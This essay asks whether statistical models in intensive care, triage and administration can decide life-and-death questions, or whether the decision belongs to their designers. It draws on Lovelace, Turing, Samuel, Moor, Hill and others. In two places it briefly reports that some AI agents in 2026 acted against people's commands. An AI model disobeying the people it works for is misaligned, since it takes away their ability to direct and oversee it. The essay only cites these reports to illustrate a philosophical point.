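# Can a statistical model take over life-and-death decisions from human judges?

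## Statistical models and the two objections to letting them decide

A statistical model is a formula, fitted to data, that turns facts about a case into a number or a recommendation. Police forces use such formulas to choose where to patrol, courts to rate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, and intensive-care units to estimate which patients will die. One London hospital's computer for predicting deaths became the subject of a public dispute. Statistical models are attractive partly because simple formulas have often predicted more accurately than experts, as Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

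Some people object that letting a computer make a life-and-death decision about a person dehumanises that person. Another objection is that a computer cannot make decisions at all, because it only carries out instructions, and that anyone who tries to give it a decision has really given it to whoever designed the model.

### A patient, some weights and a threshold

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman with pneumonia has spent two weeks on a ventilator and is not getting better. Her doctors have to choose between continuing life support and withdrawing it. In this report, a "judge" is anyone whose task is to decide a case, so her doctors are judges, as are benefits officials and judges in court.

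The doctors know a good deal about her, including her age, her breathing rate, how she responds when someone speaks to her, and what she has told her children about the kind of life she would accept. A statistical model takes some of these facts in numerical form and multiplies each by a weight, the number for how strongly that fact moves the result. Then it adds everything up. Keegan and Soares (2016), in *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality*, give the usual form for models that predict death in intensive care:

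ln(odds of death) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

The Xs are the facts, β₀ is a fixed starting value, and the other βs are the weights. The odds of death are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, adding to the total multiplies the odds.

*Developing a Mortality Risk Score in Intensive Care Units of Referral Hospitals* gives real weights from a study of 852 patients in Bahir Dar, Ethiopia, 306 of whom died. Each year of age adds 0.02 to the total, and each extra breath per minute adds 0.04. Each point on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 for deep coma to 15 for full alertness, subtracts 0.15. So if the woman's coma score drops from 15 to 9, her total rises by 0.9, which multiplies her odds of death by about two and a half. If her risk was 20 percent before the drop, it would rise to 38 percent.

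The same model adds 0.52 for a patient without community health insurance. This weight reflects only a pattern in the records, where uninsured patients died more often. Nobody at the hospitals has to think that these patients matter less, or even know the reason for the pattern.

To turn the resulting number into a recommendation, somebody has to set a threshold, the value at which the recommended action changes. A hospital might decide, for example, that doctors should raise the question of withdrawal with the family once the predicted risk passes 90 percent. People have to choose this figure because the 852 records don't contain it. A model's designer is whoever chooses its data, inputs, form and threshold. The deployer is whoever puts the model to use and gives effect to its results, typically a hospital or a public agency. A hospital that picks its own threshold is both designer and deployer.

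### What the computer may be given

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three forms of automation, and a computer on the woman's ward could be running any of them. The three forms need different data, and their results mean different things.

It could be applying a rule that people have already written down. In the winter of 2010–2011, when an influenza pandemic put intensive-care beds under pressure, doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England wrote such a rule for admissions. Marriott, Turner and colleagues (2012) then checked it against patient notes in *To admit or not to admit?* The rule relied partly on the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the grades. A score of 7 or more was a ground for admission, and 12 or more was a ground for refusal. If the woman had arrived that winter with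 a score of 9, she would have qualified for a bed, barring some other ground for refusal.

Software can apply a rule like this using only the current patient's measurements, without any records of past patients. The output is an instruction, not a forecast. Ontario's pandemic plan had a category for patients who were to receive palliative care only. *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak* reviews studies in which between 27.3 and 75.4 percent of the patients who met the criteria for that category survived. Those survival rates would make the category a very poor predictor of death, but whether it is defensible as an instruction about scarce beds depends on other considerations.

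Alternatively, the computer could run a statistical model of judges, fitted to decisions they have made, which predicts what they would decide in a new case. Those decisions can come from old files or from an experiment. *BAIT* (ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which specialists said whether they would recommend surgery for a series of invented premature babies with a severe bowel disease. The researchers then inferred from these choices how much weight the specialists gave each factor. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) applies the technique to life support. Thirty-six intensive-care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals each judged 25 invented patients, choosing whether to continue life support, continue it for a trial week, or withdraw it. The resulting model has twelve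 factors, including age, frailty, expected damage to the heart and lungs, and the values of the patient or family.

Suppose the woman was a little frail before she fell ill and could have expected to live one to five more years. Her suffering is limited, she faces a couple more weeks in intensive care, and she will probably leave with slight heart trouble, moderately damaged lungs and no other lasting harm, a future she might accept. Thoral and colleagues' published weights imply that about 63 percent of doctors would continue treatment, 29 percent would choose the trial week and 8 percent would withdraw treatment. If the only difference were that she would most likely find her future disabilities unacceptable, the figures would be 16, 29 and 55 percent.

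Those are percentages of doctors, and they don't indicate whether she would survive or what her own doctors ought to do. Ten Broeke and colleagues say that a model of judges describes what the pool of experts would do, while guidelines and protocols cover what a doctor should do.

A doctor might also describe the case to a general-purpose chatbot. Unlike the statistical model, the chatbot was not fitted to the decisions of one identifiable group of doctors about cases like hers, and its answers do not vary as doctors' answers do. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), researchers gave language models each clinical case ten times. The models often gave the same answer every time, even on cases that divided the American physicians in the comparison, who were a convenience sample.

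The Bahir Dar formula is an outcome model. Its designers fitted it to what happened to people, and it predicts an event, in this case death. Such a model needs records of many patients and many deaths. Keegan and Soares ask for at least ten deaths per factor, and APACHE IV, one of the standard systems, is based on 110,558 patients in 104 American units. The prediction is a frequency. Of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 90 percent, about 100 will live, and as Keegan and Soares point out, their survival confirms the model, but nobody can tell from the prediction whether the woman will be among them.

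A percentage from a model of doctors' choices looks the same on a screen as one from a model of patients' outcomes. The example display in Thoral and colleagues' paper shows 9 percent, meaning that only 9 percent of doctors would continue life support. If an outcome model showed a 9 percent risk of death, it would mean that about one such patient in eleven dies, which is a fairly low risk in intensive care.

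The data can also blur the difference. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of crime prediction, where designers often use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. An arrest is partly an officer's choice, so a model meant to predict what offenders will do may in good part predict what the police will do.

### Filed, shown or acted on

How a model's result affects the woman depends on how it is used. It may be filed for an audit, in which case the doctors treating her need never see it. Auditors add up the predicted risks of everyone a unit treated and compare the total with the number who actually died. They treat a ratio of actual to predicted deaths clearly above 1 as a sign of poor care, although Keegan and Soares warn that the mix of patients and errors in the data can also raise it. The British ICNARC model is used for such audits. According to *External validation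 of the intensive care national audit & research centre (ICNARC)*, a refit in 2009 drew on 194,892 admissions to 187 units, to keep these comparisons accurate and up to date.

The result may instead go to a judge who is free to decide otherwise, which makes the model an advisory tool. Thoral and colleagues designed their model for this use. The doctor fills in the twelve factors and sees the percentage of peers who would make each choice. Factors that favour continuing are marked in green and those that favour withdrawal in red. Thoral and colleagues insist that the model does not replace clinical judgement. Similarly, the health professionals in *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department* wanted death predictions as support and not as absolute truth. The paper also raises the question of who would answer for an error that a prediction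 had helped to cause.

Finally, the result may take effect without a judge's decision. Employers already run software that rejects applicants who lack a minimum qualification, and social media platforms lock users out automatically. For the woman on the ventilator, an order to withdraw treatment would take effect once her result crossed the threshold. The formula could be identical to the one the auditors use, and the deployer decides how to use it.

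### The two objections

The dehumanisation objection is that a decision about whether someone lives should come from a person who can grasp what death and suffering are, and who can see the patient as more than a row of figures. On this view, a formula can do neither, so letting it decide treats the patient as less than a person, even if the decision is a good one. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* presents the complaint as being that something which has never felt pain cannot understand why torture is wrong, not that computers would choose worse. People also raise the objection when less is at stake. Dawes overheard a young woman at a fair complaining that a psychology department had turned her down on "mere numbers", without an interview, and so could not possibly tell what she was like.

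The impossibility argument is that a computer cannot decide anything, so nobody can hand it a decision. To decide is to settle something that instructions leave open, and a computer only carries out instructions. This argument does not depend on anyone's dignity. An essay in The American Scholar states the premise about instructions most plainly: a computer does whatever people know how to order it to do. Robin Hill, in Communications of the ACM (2018), concludes that a program "implements decisions made elsewhere".

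The impossibility argument places the decision elsewhere but does not settle where. The delegation claim goes further and says that whoever hands a decision to a model really hands it to the model's designer. One could accept the argument and reject this claim. Perhaps the doctor who follows the number decides, or the hospital that installed the model, or nobody. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) discusses and rejects the view that the people who use the computer make the decisions. *The wizard behind the curtain* (Graber and Bailey, 2016) comes closer to the delegation claim, arguing that some designers of medical software should count as health care providers, with a provider's ethical duties. But designers could owe patients those duties without making the decisions.

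People often object both that nobody made the decision and that nobody treated the woman as human, probably because both complaints come from looking for a person and not finding one. Suppose her children ask who decided to stop treatment, and why. If they are told that the computer produced a figure, they have nobody to argue with. *responsibility and automated decision making draft* (2023), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), describes an applicant in this position, who probably cannot ask the computer for its reasons and finds that the institution can dodge accountability more easily. In the words of *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, the decision "seems to be made by no one", and the people affected may also conclude that the institution does not think them worth a hearing.

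Moor traces the worry about dehumanisation to responsibility as well. A computer can cause an outcome, but nobody can sue it, and people under economic pressure may stop asking whether it is any good at the task. Software may also affect the judges who use it. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, written mainly with military systems in mind, Cummings warns that software can weaken its users' sense of moral agency.

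Still, the two objections are harder to combine than their shared origin suggests. Someone who finds it degrading for a computer to decide whether the woman lives assumes that a computer can make that decision, but under the impossibility argument it cannot.

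## Does a computer that follows instructions decide anything?

The impossibility argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer only carries out instructions.
2. Carrying out instructions is not deciding.
3. So no computer decides anything.

If a computer that follows instructions never decides anything, and nobody can hand a decision to something that never decides, then a hospital that tries to let a formula choose who stays on a ventilator is confused about what it is doing. Evidence about how well the formula predicts would not change that.

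The premise that a computer follows instructions goes back to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. To discourage exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quoted the remark as one of the objections that anyone who believes machines can think has to answer.

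Lovelace's remark does not mention decisions, but Hill connects the two in *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*. She describes a program as a series of steps that assign a value, evaluate an expression or jump to another instruction. She argues that the code leaves no choice open at any step, even when the program generates "random" numbers (she sets quantum computers aside). Her best example is a program that sells a stock once it has lost a certain percentage of its value. Somebody decided on that rule beforehand, and the program uses no other information about the moment of sale. Hill concludes that the system's designers made the decision, earlier and somewhere else.

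### Lines of code and commands from people

The word "instruction" can mean a line of code or a command from a person. A line of code determines how a machine gets from one state to the next, for example by multiplying a patient's breathing rate by its weight in the model. A doctor who tells a nurse to stop the ventilator at noon is giving a command, which the nurse can misunderstand or refuse.

The argument works only if "instructions" means the same thing in both premises. If it means commands, then it is fairly plausible that carrying out instructions is not deciding, since a nurse who stops the ventilator at noon because she was told to did not decide that treatment should end. But computers do more than carry out commands, as an early checkers program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel shows.

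As Moor describes it, the program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position that could arise. The score was a weighted sum of terms, each measuring some arrangement of pieces and squares, so it resembled the formula for predicting death in intensive care. The program then played a great many games, some of them against itself, and along the way it changed the weights and tried out other terms from a stockpile. It began as a poor player and, by Moor's account, eventually beat a champion, though he adds that only a long record against varied opponents would establish how good it was.

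Samuel could not have specified the winning moves, because nobody at the time knew a procedure that guaranteed even a draw at checkers. He calculated that exploring every path through the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move and take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. He wrote code that adjusted the program's weights instead of choosing their final values himself. Similarly, nobody chose the Bahir Dar formula's weight for patients without insurance.

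A general command leaves a lot to decide. A hospital may instruct a new consultant to treat her patients well, and she will make decisions all day to do so. In the same way, even if everything Samuel's program did was a way of carrying out his one command, to win, it may still have made decisions.

Samuel thought that his machine decided nothing. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had warned that learning machines may develop strategies that baffle their programmers, and Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

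The subsidiary intentions are a problem for Samuel. The program might give up a piece now to win two later, though Samuel never formed an intention about that piece or any position like it. If the intention still counts as his because it follows from something he did intend, then by the same reasoning the consultant's choice of antibiotic belongs to the hospital board that told her to treat her patients well.

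Hill also replies that the weights in a learning system develop as the machine matches inputs to outputs, and that designers selected the matches. Where there are no matches to learn from, the machine finds regularities already in the data, and someone planned to look for them. This is true, but a plan to look for regularities is not a decision about what to do with any particular person. Hill still needs to explain why an earlier human decision to set up a process rules out a later decision within it, since it plainly doesn't when people set up committees or appoint judges.

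### Turing's reply to Lovelace

Turing had thought about learning machines ten years before Samuel and Wiener's exchange. He agreed with Douglas Hartree, another early writer on computers, that Lovelace had no evidence that the machines of her day could learn, but that her remark did not rule out a machine that could. He suspected that even the Analytical Engine might have been able to learn. With enough storage and speed, it could have been programmed to imitate any machine that works in discrete steps, including one that learns.

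People sometimes restate Lovelace's point as the claim that a machine can never surprise us. Turing answered that machines surprised him all the time, because nobody sees every consequence of a fact on learning it. This is a weak defence of the idea that computers decide, because the result of long division can also surprise people, and long division involves no decision. Hill accepts that programmers often do not know what their code will do, but says that the result is still an implication of what they wrote.

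Turing's remarks on learning are more useful. He admits that a learning machine looks paradoxical, because learning is supposed to change its rules, yet its rules of operation must cover everything that could ever happen to it and so can never change. His answer is that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold temporarily. He suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in force while Congress changes the laws made under it. In Samuel's program, the weights changed while the procedure for adjusting them stayed the same. Samuel could order the adjustments without knowing how to order the play that resulted. Turing expected that a machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

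Turing also described how a machine could take commands in addition to running its code. In his example, a teacher tells the machine, "Do your homework now," and the machine stores the fact that the teacher said this. If it has also stored the statement that everything the teacher says is true, it derives the command, and its construction ensures that it then starts its homework. Without that second statement, the machine would still execute its code perfectly but would not do the homework. In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had acted against people's commands while still running their code.

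### What deciding takes

If an instruction is a line of code, then computers do only carry out instructions, except when they malfunction. Anyone who concludes that computers decide nothing must still show that carrying out instructions can never amount to deciding.

Moor distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means selecting a course of action by any means, so anyone who picks a card for a magician has made a decision. In the broad sense, it also includes what leads up to the selection, such as finding out what the options are and weighing them. An opponent of computer decisions can accept that computers make decisions in the narrow sense, in which people also use coins to make decisions, but deny that they do so in the broad sense.

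Moor replies that Samuel's program decides in the broad sense. On each turn, it has to find the moves it can make, work out where they lead, compare them and choose one. It compares them using a polynomial, but a patient human player could use the same polynomial and would still be deciding her moves.

This reply works well for checkers but much less well for the models in intensive care. Software that applies the Bahir Dar formula and a threshold does not compare how the woman on the ventilator would fare with continued treatment, a trial week or withdrawal. In the broad sense, such software decides nothing, and it has a lot in common with Hill's stock-selling program. So Moor can be right that some computers decide while Hill is right about the simple formulas that people actually worry about.

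Some medical software comes closer to what Moor has in mind. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, prompted a doctor for a patient's laboratory results and worked out which bacteria were likely to be present. It then prompted for details such as allergies and the state of the kidneys and liver, and recommended drugs. The program had over 200 rules for getting from facts to conclusions, but none of them was a ready-made answer for a particular patient. It could also show how it had reached its recommendations, and experts in a preliminary evaluation found the recommendations acceptable in 75 percent of cases. MYCIN could work out which drugs to give, but people only let it advise.

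To the possible objection that deciding has to be conscious, Moor answers that people make many decisions without being aware of them. A driver in heavy traffic may brake, change lanes and let someone in while thinking about something else. This shows that a decision need not be conscious, but not that something with no consciousness at all could make one. The driver wants to get home, learned to drive with full attention, and would notice at once if a child ran into the road. Perhaps her unconscious decisions count as decisions only because they are part of a conscious life. Moor does not consider this possibility, and his examples can't rule it out because they are all about conscious beings.

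### Deciding and being responsible

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, philosophers at the University of Helsinki, also treat programming as an obstacle. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they argue that robots, because they are engineered, cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires. This does not support the impossibility argument, although it may seem to.

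Sceptics of robot autonomy usually say that robots lack some capacity, such as consciousness or emotion, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä grant that engineers could build in every capacity anyone has asked for, then ask how the robot came to have them. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann, a philosopher, works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth cares more about other things, until their dean secretly has brainwashers give her Ann's values. Beth now works like Ann and, on reflection, approves of her life. Mele still denies that she is autonomous, because her values came from manipulation and she cannot shed them.

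Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot's goals are like Beth's. Learning doesn't change this, because a robot would do nothing, and so learn nothing, unless its makers had first given it a goal, such as maximising a reward. One objection is that genes and upbringing shape people just as thoroughly. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of shaping matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to the way people normally acquire their values. But they also allow that the manipulation need not come from an agent, so it is hard to see why evolution, which gave people an aversion to pain that they cannot shed either, does not undermine their autonomy too.

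Even if this objection fails, the argument shows at most that robots aren't responsible, not that they can't decide. Hakli and Mäkelä write that robots "can make decisions", and in 2019 they described algorithms as making decisions in stock trading and medical diagnosis. Similarly, Beth may not be responsible for caring so much about philosophy, but she still decides each morning which paper to work on.

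Floridi and Sanders (2004), whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) summarises, would count some artificial agents as moral agents that can be accountable without being responsible, much as people correct a dog that has damaged something without thinking it guilty. Whether a system qualifies depends on the level of abstraction, which is roughly how much of the machinery a description leaves out. A computer described as circuits only switches currents, and a person described as cells would not qualify either. A system can qualify if a higher-level description shows it to be interactive, autonomous and adaptive. It does not need free will, but it must act as if it had intentions and could choose. Samuel's program might well qualify, but the Bahir Dar formula would not, because it stays the same however many patients it rates and so is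 not adaptive.

The encyclopedia also cites several critics. Stahl argues that computers cannot reason morally because they do not understand the information they process. He thinks that understanding a moral statement requires taking part in the form of life that gives it meaning. Véliz calls computers "moral zombies" because they may act like moral agents but feel nothing. Johnson holds that computers have no mental states, that any purposes they serve come from their designers and users, and that calling them agents distracts attention from those people.

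These critics are discussing moral agency, but their points could easily supply what the impossibility argument lacks. Perhaps nothing can decide whether a woman lives unless it understands what death is. That is a serious view, and it implies that no formula used in intensive care makes such a decision. But this requirement doesn't depend on whether something follows instructions. A machine that ran on code and understood death would meet it, and a tree, which follows nobody's instructions, would not. Someone who thinks that computers can never understand anything has to argue for that, as Stahl does, because the fact that they run programs doesn't establish it.

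### Clerks and brains

Suppose a nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital applies the pandemic rule by hand and refuses a patient a bed because his SOFA score is too high. Many people would say that she hasn't decided anything about this patient, and that the doctors who wrote the rule made the decision. A clerk who rejects an application for being a day late is in the same position.

If a nurse decides nothing when she applies a rule that leaves no room for judgment, neither does software that applies the same rule. The impossibility argument gets this case right, but only because of the rule, which would leave a person just as little to decide. A rule such as "admit those most likely to benefit" does leave room for judgment, so the nurse would have to decide. A defender of the argument needs some other reason for saying that a computer in her place would not.

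One possible reason is that the nurse can always stop applying the rule. She may notice that the score is high only because of a faulty blood test, and call someone. The software can do this only if somebody has provided for it. This difference between most people and most software matters a great deal on a ward, but it doesn't separate people from computers as such. Software can depart from a command, as the agents in the 2026 reports did, though it cannot depart from its code. The nurse likewise cannot depart from whatever laws govern her brain.

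The most serious problem for the argument is that brains follow the laws of nature. What a brain does next depends on its present state, its inputs and those laws. If following code rules out deciding because code leaves nothing open, then following physical law would seem to rule it out too, which would mean that nobody has ever decided anything.

A natural reply is that physical laws aren't instructions, since they describe what happens and don't tell anyone what to do. Turing drew a similar line between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour. People can be conscious of rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, and act on them. A law of behaviour describes what people do, such as that a man squeaks if someone pinches him. Turing agreed that no complete set of rules of conduct covers what people do, but it doesn't follow that there are no complete laws of their behaviour. Failing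 to find such laws would also prove little. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer an untried number.

But if this distinction answers the objection for the brain, it answers it for the computer as well. Code puts a processor into a state from which certain changes follow. The processor doesn't understand the code and comply with it, as the nurse does with the doctor's order. In that respect code is much more like a law of behaviour than a rule of conduct. The remaining difference is in origin, since somebody wrote the code and nobody wrote the laws of nature. Hakli and Mäkelä try to explain why origin matters, though they think it affects responsibility.

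Samuel saw that his argument could apply to people too. To disagree with him about machines, he wrote, one would have to believe either in magic or that man's will is an illusion and his actions "are as mechanical as the machine's". He thus avoids concluding that people decide nothing by assuming that human action isn't mechanical. Many philosophers would accept that assumption, and with it the argument does distinguish people from computers. But the assumption is a large and disputed claim about free will, and nothing in his argument supports it. Someone who thinks that people can decide even though their brains obey physical law will need a different reason for denying that computers can.

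A nondeterministic machine would not help either. Turing recommended giving learning machines a random element, since random search often finds solutions faster than going through the possibilities in order. If true randomness came from a physical source, the code would no longer determine the result. But a program that withdrew treatment on the toss of a coin would not decide any more than one that compared the options and always chose the best.

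### How much of this is about a word

Logic puts some decisions beyond computers. One is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Moor explains that no computer can do this for every program, given the standard assumption that a Turing machine (Turing's abstract model of a computer) can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can. He adds that the limit seems to apply to people too. The proof starts from an exact definition of a computer and shows that supposing one could solve the problem leads to a contradiction.

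Nobody has derived a contradiction from the statement that a computer decided to stop a patient's treatment. One can create a contradiction by defining deciding as something only a conscious being or a person does and adding that computers are neither, but that definition gives people who use the word differently no reason to change their minds about anything except vocabulary. So the claim that a computer's deciding is logically impossible fails. Even Joseph Weizenbaum, whose attack on computer judges Moor quotes, grants that computers can make judicial decisions and objects only that people ought not to let them.

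Part of the disagreement between Hill and Moor is about vocabulary. Even if they agreed about everything that happened inside the machine while Samuel's program played a game, Hill would refuse to call any of it deciding. She admits that English has no good substitute, and the best she can offer is "the result of the programmed assumptions is that X". Both also have practical reasons for their choice of words. Hill fears that talk of algorithms deciding will make people feel helpless, or lead them to try to persuade or tame a program instead of rejecting its use. Moor fears that people will underestimate computers if they are told that computers never decide, since in his view delegating the power to decide means delegating control. Both fears seem reasonable, but neither has much bearing on whether computers decide.

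Hill's phrase can also help test which questions are about more than wording. Suppose the woman's doctors tell her children that stopping treatment is the result of the programmed assumptions. The children can still ask whether anyone considered their mother's case before treatment stopped, whether the software could have responded to something unusual about her, and whether anything involved in the outcome understood what it would mean for her to die. The answers would be the same if the doctors had said that the computer decided.

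Even if computers cannot decide, it does not follow that nobody can hand them a decision. Moor distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the power to make them, which requires being in the right position and having the authority. Many people may have the ability to make an American president's decisions, but only one at a time has the power. He uses this distinction against those who say that people merely use computers to make decisions, since voters also use a president to make decisions and the president still decides.

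Something can also have the power to settle a matter without the ability to decide it. Two football captains who agree to abide by a coin toss give the coin the power to settle who kicks off, although it cannot decide anything. A hospital gives a formula the same power if it lets the result take effect before anybody looks at the case. The result then settles what happens to the woman, even if Hill is right that no computer has ever made a decision.

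## If the computer does not decide, does its designer?

Suppose that software stops the woman's treatment, and that Hill is right to say the software decided nothing. It is tempting to conclude that whoever designed the software did the deciding. The reasoning behind this delegation claim is as follows:

1. Every decision has a decider.
2. When a computer carries out instructions, the decider is whoever fixed the instructions.
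3. So anyone who hands a decision to a computer has really handed it to the designer.

The impossibility argument alone does not establish that the designer decides. It shows at most that the computer does not, so the decision could still belong to the hospital, a doctor who accepted the result, several people together, or nobody.

"Decision" can mean either an act of deciding, which someone must perform, or an outcome, which can come about without anyone choosing it, as when a coin toss settles which team kicks off. The end of the woman's treatment is an outcome, so it does not follow that somebody decided on it. Anyone who thinks that a person did has to say when that person made the decision.

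The premise about who fixed the instructions has a different problem. Ten hospitals could use the same formula. Nine might file the results for an audit, while the tenth connects the formula to an order that withdraws treatment once the predicted risk of death passes 90 percent. The designers did the same work for all ten and may not know what the tenth is doing, but a high result ends treatment only there. The tenth hospital made that difference, so it seems wrong to say that the designers decided and the hospital did not.

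The tenth hospital became a designer when it chose a threshold, but if everyone whose choices helped produce the result counts as a designer, the woman's children learn almost nothing from the delegation claim. The claim was interesting because it seemed to move the decision from the ward to a software company or research team that had never met her.

### Deciding a policy and deciding a case

A designer who chooses a threshold sets a policy for everyone whose result passes it. Whether to stop treating this particular woman is a separate decision about one case, and the designer may have finished work years before she fell ill.

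Suppose her son wrote the software, including the instruction to withdraw treatment above 90 percent, and he learns of her death the next day. He decided that treatment should stop for everyone above 90 percent, which included her. But he never considered whether to stop treating his mother, and it would be false as well as cruel to tell him that he had decided to.

People can be responsible for what happens in cases they never decided. A man who lays a land mine doesn't know who will step on it, but nobody thinks that this excuses him. He decides to kill or maim whoever comes along, and he is to blame for what happens to a child who steps on the mine, although he never decided anything about that child. The delegation claim probably owes much of its appeal to the thought that somebody has to be responsible for the woman's death, but somebody may well be responsible without having decided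 her case.

Policies also differ in how much they leave for the people who apply them to decide. The delegation claim is closest to true for rules like the Countess of Chester's, which left a nurse almost nothing to decide. Even there, the hospital's own staff wrote the rule, so the decision had not gone to an outsider.

### From officials to system builders

The best support for the delegation claim comes from public administration. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how software took over the work of officials at two Dutch agencies.

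One of the agencies awarded student grants, and its officials once had a great deal of freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. Under a 1986 law, clerks typed in the forms and the computer did the rest, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected to the result.

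The other agency collects speeding fines. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a court had the final decision. Since then, cameras have recorded most offences and a computer has sent out the fines. A driver who exceeds the limit by 15 kilometres an hour pays a fixed amount, whatever the circumstances. Prosecutors could once reduce a fine if a traffic sign was missing, but the new law doesn't allow it.

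Bovens and Zouridis conclude that system designers, together with the legal staff and IT experts around them, are the new equivalents of the old officials. Someone has to turn the vague terms in laws into exact definitions for the software, and the choice of definition affects who gets how much. For example, the designers of the student-grant system built one reading of the rules on travel expenses into the algorithm. An administrative court did not accept that reading.

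This is good evidence that designers decide matters which the law leaves open, and that programming is not just clerical work. But they decide policy. Bovens and Zouridis themselves write that the designers' power lies in drafting rules, not in applying them to individual cases. When the head of the department saw a student get out of a car, he made a decision about that student. The designers gained power over every applicant's travel expenses, but nobody took over his power to respond to one applicant's car. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) likewise contrasts the new agencies with older ones in which a person judged each case.

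The remedies that Bovens and Zouridis propose also fit this reading. They want hardship clauses for people whose circumstances the algorithm does not cover, and they suggest that agencies guarantee that a staff member will assess a person's situation on request. This guarantee would be less necessary if the designers had already considered each person.

Their account covers large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and expressly excludes health workers and judges. So it doesn't show that discretion in intensive care, where doctors still discuss patients one at a time, has moved to designers. But it does suggest what could happen if a hospital began to treat withdrawal of life support as a routine transaction.

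### The designer's intentions in the machine

In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) offers a more philosophical reason for looking to designers. She starts from a standard account of action with five conditions. The agent must have mental states, including beliefs, desires and an intention to act. The agent must do something outwardly, such as moving an arm, and the mental states must cause this behaviour. The behaviour must have an effect in the world, and the effect must fall on someone who can benefit or suffer from it. Johnson thinks computers meet every condition except the one about mental states. In one of her examples, a computer sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine. On her view the computer does not intend to turn it off, because such intentions arise from an agent's freedom.

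But Johnson distinguishes computers from storms and falling rocks, because people make computers for a purpose, and that purpose shapes what a computer does in use. So someone who acts with a computer acts partly through its designer's intentions. A supporter of the delegation claim could say that those intentions still affect what happens on the ward long after the designer has left.

This is plausible, and it is a good reason to include designers in any account of what happened to the woman, but not to leave out everyone else. Johnson holds that designer, artefact and user all contribute to such an action, and that people should evaluate all three.

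Her conditions also create a difficulty for the delegation claim, although she does not use them this way. Under those conditions, the software did not act, because it did not intend to stop the woman's treatment. Its designers did not intend to stop it either. They had intentions about a formula, and perhaps about patients above a threshold, but not about her. If a general intention is enough to make someone the decider, the hospital managers who installed the software to withdraw treatment above 90 percent qualify at least as well as the designers.

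### The Denver bullet study

A dispute over police ammunition in Denver shows how several groups can share the work behind a life-and-death decision. Hammond and Adelman, two researchers who helped settle the dispute, described it in a 1976 publication, and Dawes retells their account.

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullet because, they said, it did too little to stop a wounded person from firing back. Their chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which supposedly flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-point bullets were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets and looked for ballistics experts to support their side. As a result, policymakers and ballistics experts each made poor judgements about the other's field.

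Hammond and Adelman separated these tasks. They found out from the policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, and arrived at three measures. Stopping effectiveness was the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire. The other two were the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each measure. The policymakers could not agree on how much each measure should count, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. With the ratings on a common scale, this gives each bullet a score:

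stopping effectiveness − risk of serious injury − risk to bystanders

The score works like the Bahir Dar formula, except that nobody fitted these weights to data. It led to a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one the police were using and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. This bullet was also less likely to cause injury than the one the police had recommended. The city council and all the other parties accepted it.

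The policymakers decided what mattered. The experts judged matters of fact, and their judgments eliminated every bullet that was worse than some other bullet on one measure, effectiveness or harm, and no better on the other. Dawes notes that this left eight bullets, and that any set of weights would have picked one of them. Hammond and Adelman had the role closest to a designer's, and their weights influenced which of the eight ranked first. But the weights were only a proposal, and the council could have rejected the bullet, so it seems most accurate to say that the council made the decision with a lot of help from others.

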